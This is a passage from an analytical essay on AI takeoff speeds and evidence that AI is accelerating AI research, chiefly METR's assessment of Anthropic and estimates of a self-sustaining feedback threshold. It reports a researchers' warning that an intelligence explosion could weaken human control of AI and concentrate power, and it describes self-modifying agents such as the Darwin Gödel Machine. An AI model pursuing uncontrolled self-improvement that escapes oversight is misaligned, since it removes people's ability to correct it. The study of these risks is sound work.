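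In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects change to be continuous but very fast. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. He thinks the best counterargument is that humans achieved far more than chimpanzees despite a modest biological difference. He responds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers make each AI as useful as they can.

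According to AI Impacts, a research group, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast. The example with fivefold growth in AI's contribution fails this test, because output more than doubles in the fifth year without having doubled over the previous four.

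Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. That is reasonable for many uses, and it makes a jump from no impact to total dominance unlikely. But the assumption can fail when the work left to humans limits the pace, since an AI that does 99 per cent of research could speed it up ten times as much as one that does 90 per cent. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

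### Jumps in the history of technology

History gives a rough idea of how often technology jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured the size of jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

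A study of 38 trends found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends contained such a jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress.

Sudden jumps can happen in different ways. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. That jump involved new physics and a chain reaction with a true threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes this jump to steady improvement. Aircraft had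 been getting faster for years, but their speed mattered for crossing the Atlantic only once they could fly that far.

How sudden a jump looks depends on the expected curve, as ship sizes show. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve fitted to the sizes of British warships, which rose to infinity in the late 1860s. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

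This survey only partly tests the theories about AI. It is a search for jumps in the level of a technology, but crossing Burtsev's threshold at first changes only how fast small gains grow or fade. Changes in the rate of progress are closer to what the models describe. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in that rate, and in 14 of them the change coincided with a jump, though this was a quick observation that needs checking.

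### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Ord's argument does not refute this warning, because the warning does not require anything to become infinite. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

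Their main calculation starts from full automation and uses the same growth equation as other recent work, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what used to be a year's progress then takes five weeks.

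That timing depends on uncertain estimates. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three areas also include ratios below 1, at which progress would slow down.

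The calculation also leaves out delays and shortages of computing power. In the calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the end of the 17 months, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If a gain required a new training run, the calculation would include about six doublings before that run finished. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, or shorten it by training faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

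A more abrupt change could come from the number of AI researchers. Leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If an expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

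The step from thousands of researchers to millions would be less abrupt if, as Christiano expects, slightly worse AI researchers came first. They too could run in millions of copies, and would have made some of the easier discoveries before better AI researchers arrived. Having to share the same chips for experiments would also limit what the extra researchers could do.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They argue that governments should prepare anyway, because an explosion could outpace society's ability to adapt, weaken human control of AI and let a few people or states gain overwhelming power. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they write. In Burtsev's model, feedback could pass the threshold well before anyone noticed an acceleration, which is another reason to prepare early.

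Governments would need to watch more than the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI. Ord would add the generation times for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning. Burtsev's three-laboratory case suggests also tracking how improvements spread between companies, because the industry as a whole could cross the threshold while every company's figures stayed below it.

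## Has AI research crossed the threshold?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before. AI probably caused most of the speed-up. But nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding staff and computing power, and much of the evidence that might settle this is confidential.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

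The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

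METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of ability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between them. This allows models to be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable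 with Epoch AI's.

The index becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark and a model 10 points better scores 90 per cent. Under the usual S-shaped curve, models 20 and 30 points better than the first score 98.8 and 99.9 per cent. The last 10 points of ability add only about one percentage point to the score, which a few faulty questions could hide. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models.

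Analysts test for a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. METR found that the line after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the line before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

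A fit with two straight lines can show that progress sped up, but not that it is still speeding up, because the fit assumes a constant pace after the break.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

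Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it did not want to help other AI developers move faster. Even with this evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the assessment therefore provides stronger support for the claim that progress sped up than for the claim about why.

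### Other explanations for the speed-up

One rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a better training method later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company thus sped up once, and nobody had attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

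Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and the changes that came with them. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may have neglected that kind of task in recent reinforcement learning.

This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept the pace high since then, and a straight line at double the old slope fits both. Other companies' results could help show which is right. OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily, so it should show a second acceleration if AI assistance is the cause, but not necessarily if the cause was a delayed change of method at Anthropic.

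Model size is another possible cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores in spring 2026 were far above Anthropic's earlier trend. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger class. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The article also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent ones, which would exaggerate the jump. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the size explanation, and its explanation that Anthropic may tune less than its rivals conflicts with the suggestion about benchmarks.

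Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Including the newer internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

An industry's growth can also accelerate when no individual company's growth does. Todd gives the example of revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their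 total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. METR avoids this problem by focusing on one company, but its result may not apply to the rest of the industry.

### Anthropic's own measurements

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark report that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools began writing much of it. They call this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

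Tom's Hardware lists other results from Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its products and systems. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. All these figures come from Anthropic and are unaudited.

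How much more research eight times as much code implies depends on how coding combines with a researcher's other work. If coding makes up a third of the useful work, and every kind of work keeps its weight, the gain is the cube root of eight, or 2. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher could produce eight times as much useful code only by doing eight times as much of everything. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and found a gain from coding agents above 2 in all of them. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument.

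Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Their median estimate for speed was 3 times. The speed and value estimates differ partly because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Anthropic's staff reported a twofold gain in February 2026 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI helped as much as having every employee think, talk and write code four times as fast would, and gives a best guess of about 1.55 times.

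Benchmarks may exaggerate the gain too. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes that passed an automatic test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. An AI that passes twice as many tests may therefore not produce twice as much usable work.

### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

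In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

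In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

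A figure of 1.97 is practically the same as 2, given the uncertainty. The policy threshold is useful as a warning, but it concerns the speed of progress, and crossing it would not make progress self-sustaining.

### The 15 per cent condition

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. Their September 2026 estimate multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

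1. **The return to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so this ratio, *r* in the growth equation, is 1.
2. **The effect of AI capability on research effort.** This is the percentage increase in effort from one more ECI point. It is the least certain of the three.
3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Across past models, multiplying training compute by *x* added about 6.5 × ln *x* points to the ECI. Better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

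With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or once every 4.5 ECI points, to keep up the pace. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by a proportion of at least 1/6.5, or 0.154, which Cunningham and colleagues round to 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

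To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. The models are 16 points apart. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and coding is only part of research, so the true average was probably lower.

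But the feedback may have been stronger recently than its average since early 2025. The reported gain rose from twofold to fourfold within a few months of 2026. If research productivity really doubled over fewer than 4.5 ECI points, the feedback was above the threshold during that time.

The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold annual progress across all stages of training. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold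 in six months.

They suggest a second way to estimate the strength of the feedback. If a company divides its spending sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in AI research labour raises research effort in proportion to that labour's share of spending, so by 0.5 per cent if the share is half. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. The share was probably far lower when Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, so even 9 per cent looks high. But the older studies predate modern agents, and a company whose AI is improving quickly may not yet have adjusted its spending.

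### How progress can double below the threshold

METR's estimate and the 9 per cent figure need not conflict, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. A first gain from new staff or chips therefore leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. The total approaches 2.3 times the first gain. If a company keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate, its AI will eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. If the company stops adding them, progress slows.

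The table repeats this calculation for other assumptions about how much more productive research became over the 16 points. The percentages are continuous growth rates, as in the estimates above:

| Gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 3% | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
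| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 6.4 times |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | Keeps rising |

Just below the threshold, small differences in the loop's strength have very large effects. Raising it from 0.56 to 0.84 almost triples the eventual pace, without making progress self-sustaining.

Progress reaches its eventual pace only after several cycles of the feedback loop. A doubling within one year therefore suggests that the feedback was somewhat stronger than 0.56 or that something else helped, as METR believes happened in late 2025. If Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 is right, feedback accounts for only a small part of the doubling.

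Further measurements could show which account is wrong. If Anthropic's progress stays at about double the old rate while its staff and computing power grow as before, the loop is plausibly at about half the critical strength. If the pace settles well above 2.3 times the old rate, the 9 per cent estimate was too low. If it keeps rising for years without faster growth in staff or computing power, that would be evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. Because amplification starts slowly just above the threshold, a year or two of data might not be enough to tell whether the loop has crossed it.

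### Systems that improve their own tools

Smaller loops, in which an AI system improves part of how it is built, are easier to observe. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a computer program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best versions. One of its discoveries made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to speed up the training of the family of models it runs on.

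This gain could not compound far. The figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so speeding it up could never save more than that. If each cycle of improvement made training 1 per cent more efficient, doubling its efficiency would take about 70 cycles. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own software. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and tries to improve many of them, not only the current best. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, and from 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Scores were lower in versions of the experiment where the agent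 making the changes stayed the same. Some improvements therefore helped to produce later ones, a modest form of compounding. But the language model inside the agent never changed, so better software could only bring out more of what the model could already do.

In Anthropic's speed test, each new model starts with the same training code, so the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup shows how much better the models became at one task, not how far a single system can go by building on its own work. The possible speedup in such tasks is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so it can run at most twice as fast.

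They list rapid diminishing returns from AI working alone on algorithms as one of the best arguments against a self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers have often seen this informally, and Cunningham and Manish Shetty have built a mathematical model of it. Another argument is that much of what looks like progress in algorithms has come from better data. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-off gain. Designing problems for reinforcement learning could keep producing gains for longer, and AI may be able to help with it.

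AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine could each change only a small part of AI development, so neither rules out a self-sustaining loop. An AI research group that could change the data, the algorithms and the training process would have more ways to get past any one limit. METR assessed that wider process and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed parts of the assessment, including the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

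### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a doubled pace is more dramatic than it sounds, because people's work is only one input to progress. The argument has three steps:

1. **Software has to more than double its pace.** Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If compute continues to grow as before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
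2. **Labour has to grow by the square of that.** If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only the first has increased, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Ideas run out faster.** After several months at the higher pace, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so maintaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

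This is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff. Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about 12 times from the latest internal models. In Kwa's analysis, doubling the overall rate of research and development, which is a different target, takes much less labour, and researchers need to be only about 3.5 times as productive. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's first and third steps, which a doubling of research alone does not involve.

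Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, because each doubling of the overall pace requires much more labour. If algorithms and compute contribute equally at the start, the first doubling takes 9 times the original labour. The second requires algorithms to improve 7 times as fast as they originally did, which takes 49 times the original labour. AI's contribution would therefore have to grow more than fivefold between the first doubling and the second, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The reported gains of 2, 4 and 12 times during 2026 suggest that such growth is possible, but they are the least reliable evidence available.

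Those reports also do not place Anthropic above the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If labour counts for half of research effort, a 12-fold gain in labour raises effort by a factor of 3.5. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is 8 per cent per point. The internal models have probably gained more than 16 points, which would make the increase per point smaller.

Forecasters had expected slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave a median chance of 8 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is a good reason to raise such forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about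 what happens after the first doubling.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel changed this view in November, mainly because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics may be a poor guide to the timing, however, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea about AI often requires training a model.

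Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of the returns to research, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two positions are closer than the dates suggest, because a 20 per cent chance within about two years is substantial and full automation is harder than matching the best AI researchers.

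### Measurements that would decide

Cunningham and colleagues go into more detail than Chan and colleagues about what AI companies should disclose. They list the figures they would need for a better estimate, several of which companies could publish without revealing their methods:

| Measurement | Public evidence so far | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity with older and newer models | Self-reports, mostly about coding | Whether an ECI point adds 15 per cent or much less |
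| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | None, apart from OpenAI's figure for growth in its share of compute | Whether the feedback is plausibly near the threshold |
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How fast algorithms are improving, and so where the threshold lies |
| Growth in researchers and experimental compute | Total staff grew about two- to threefold a year; few details on research teams | How much of the speed-up comes from ordinary investment |
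| Share of technical advances that AI produced | No overall measure | How much AI contributes beyond writing code |

Counts of discoveries could supplement benchmarks. In an August 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. These records count actual results rather than test scores, but a rise in discoveries may come from people searching harder, and results in all three fields are fairly easy to check.

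A randomised trial would provide the most direct evidence. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staff and computing power, and compare their progress. Models one ECI point apart would differ too little for a clear result. With a five-point gap, teams using the newer model would be about 2.2 times as productive at the threshold, and about 1.5 times as productive under the current estimate. The trial would have to measure finished improvements to AI systems, since a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for its experiments.
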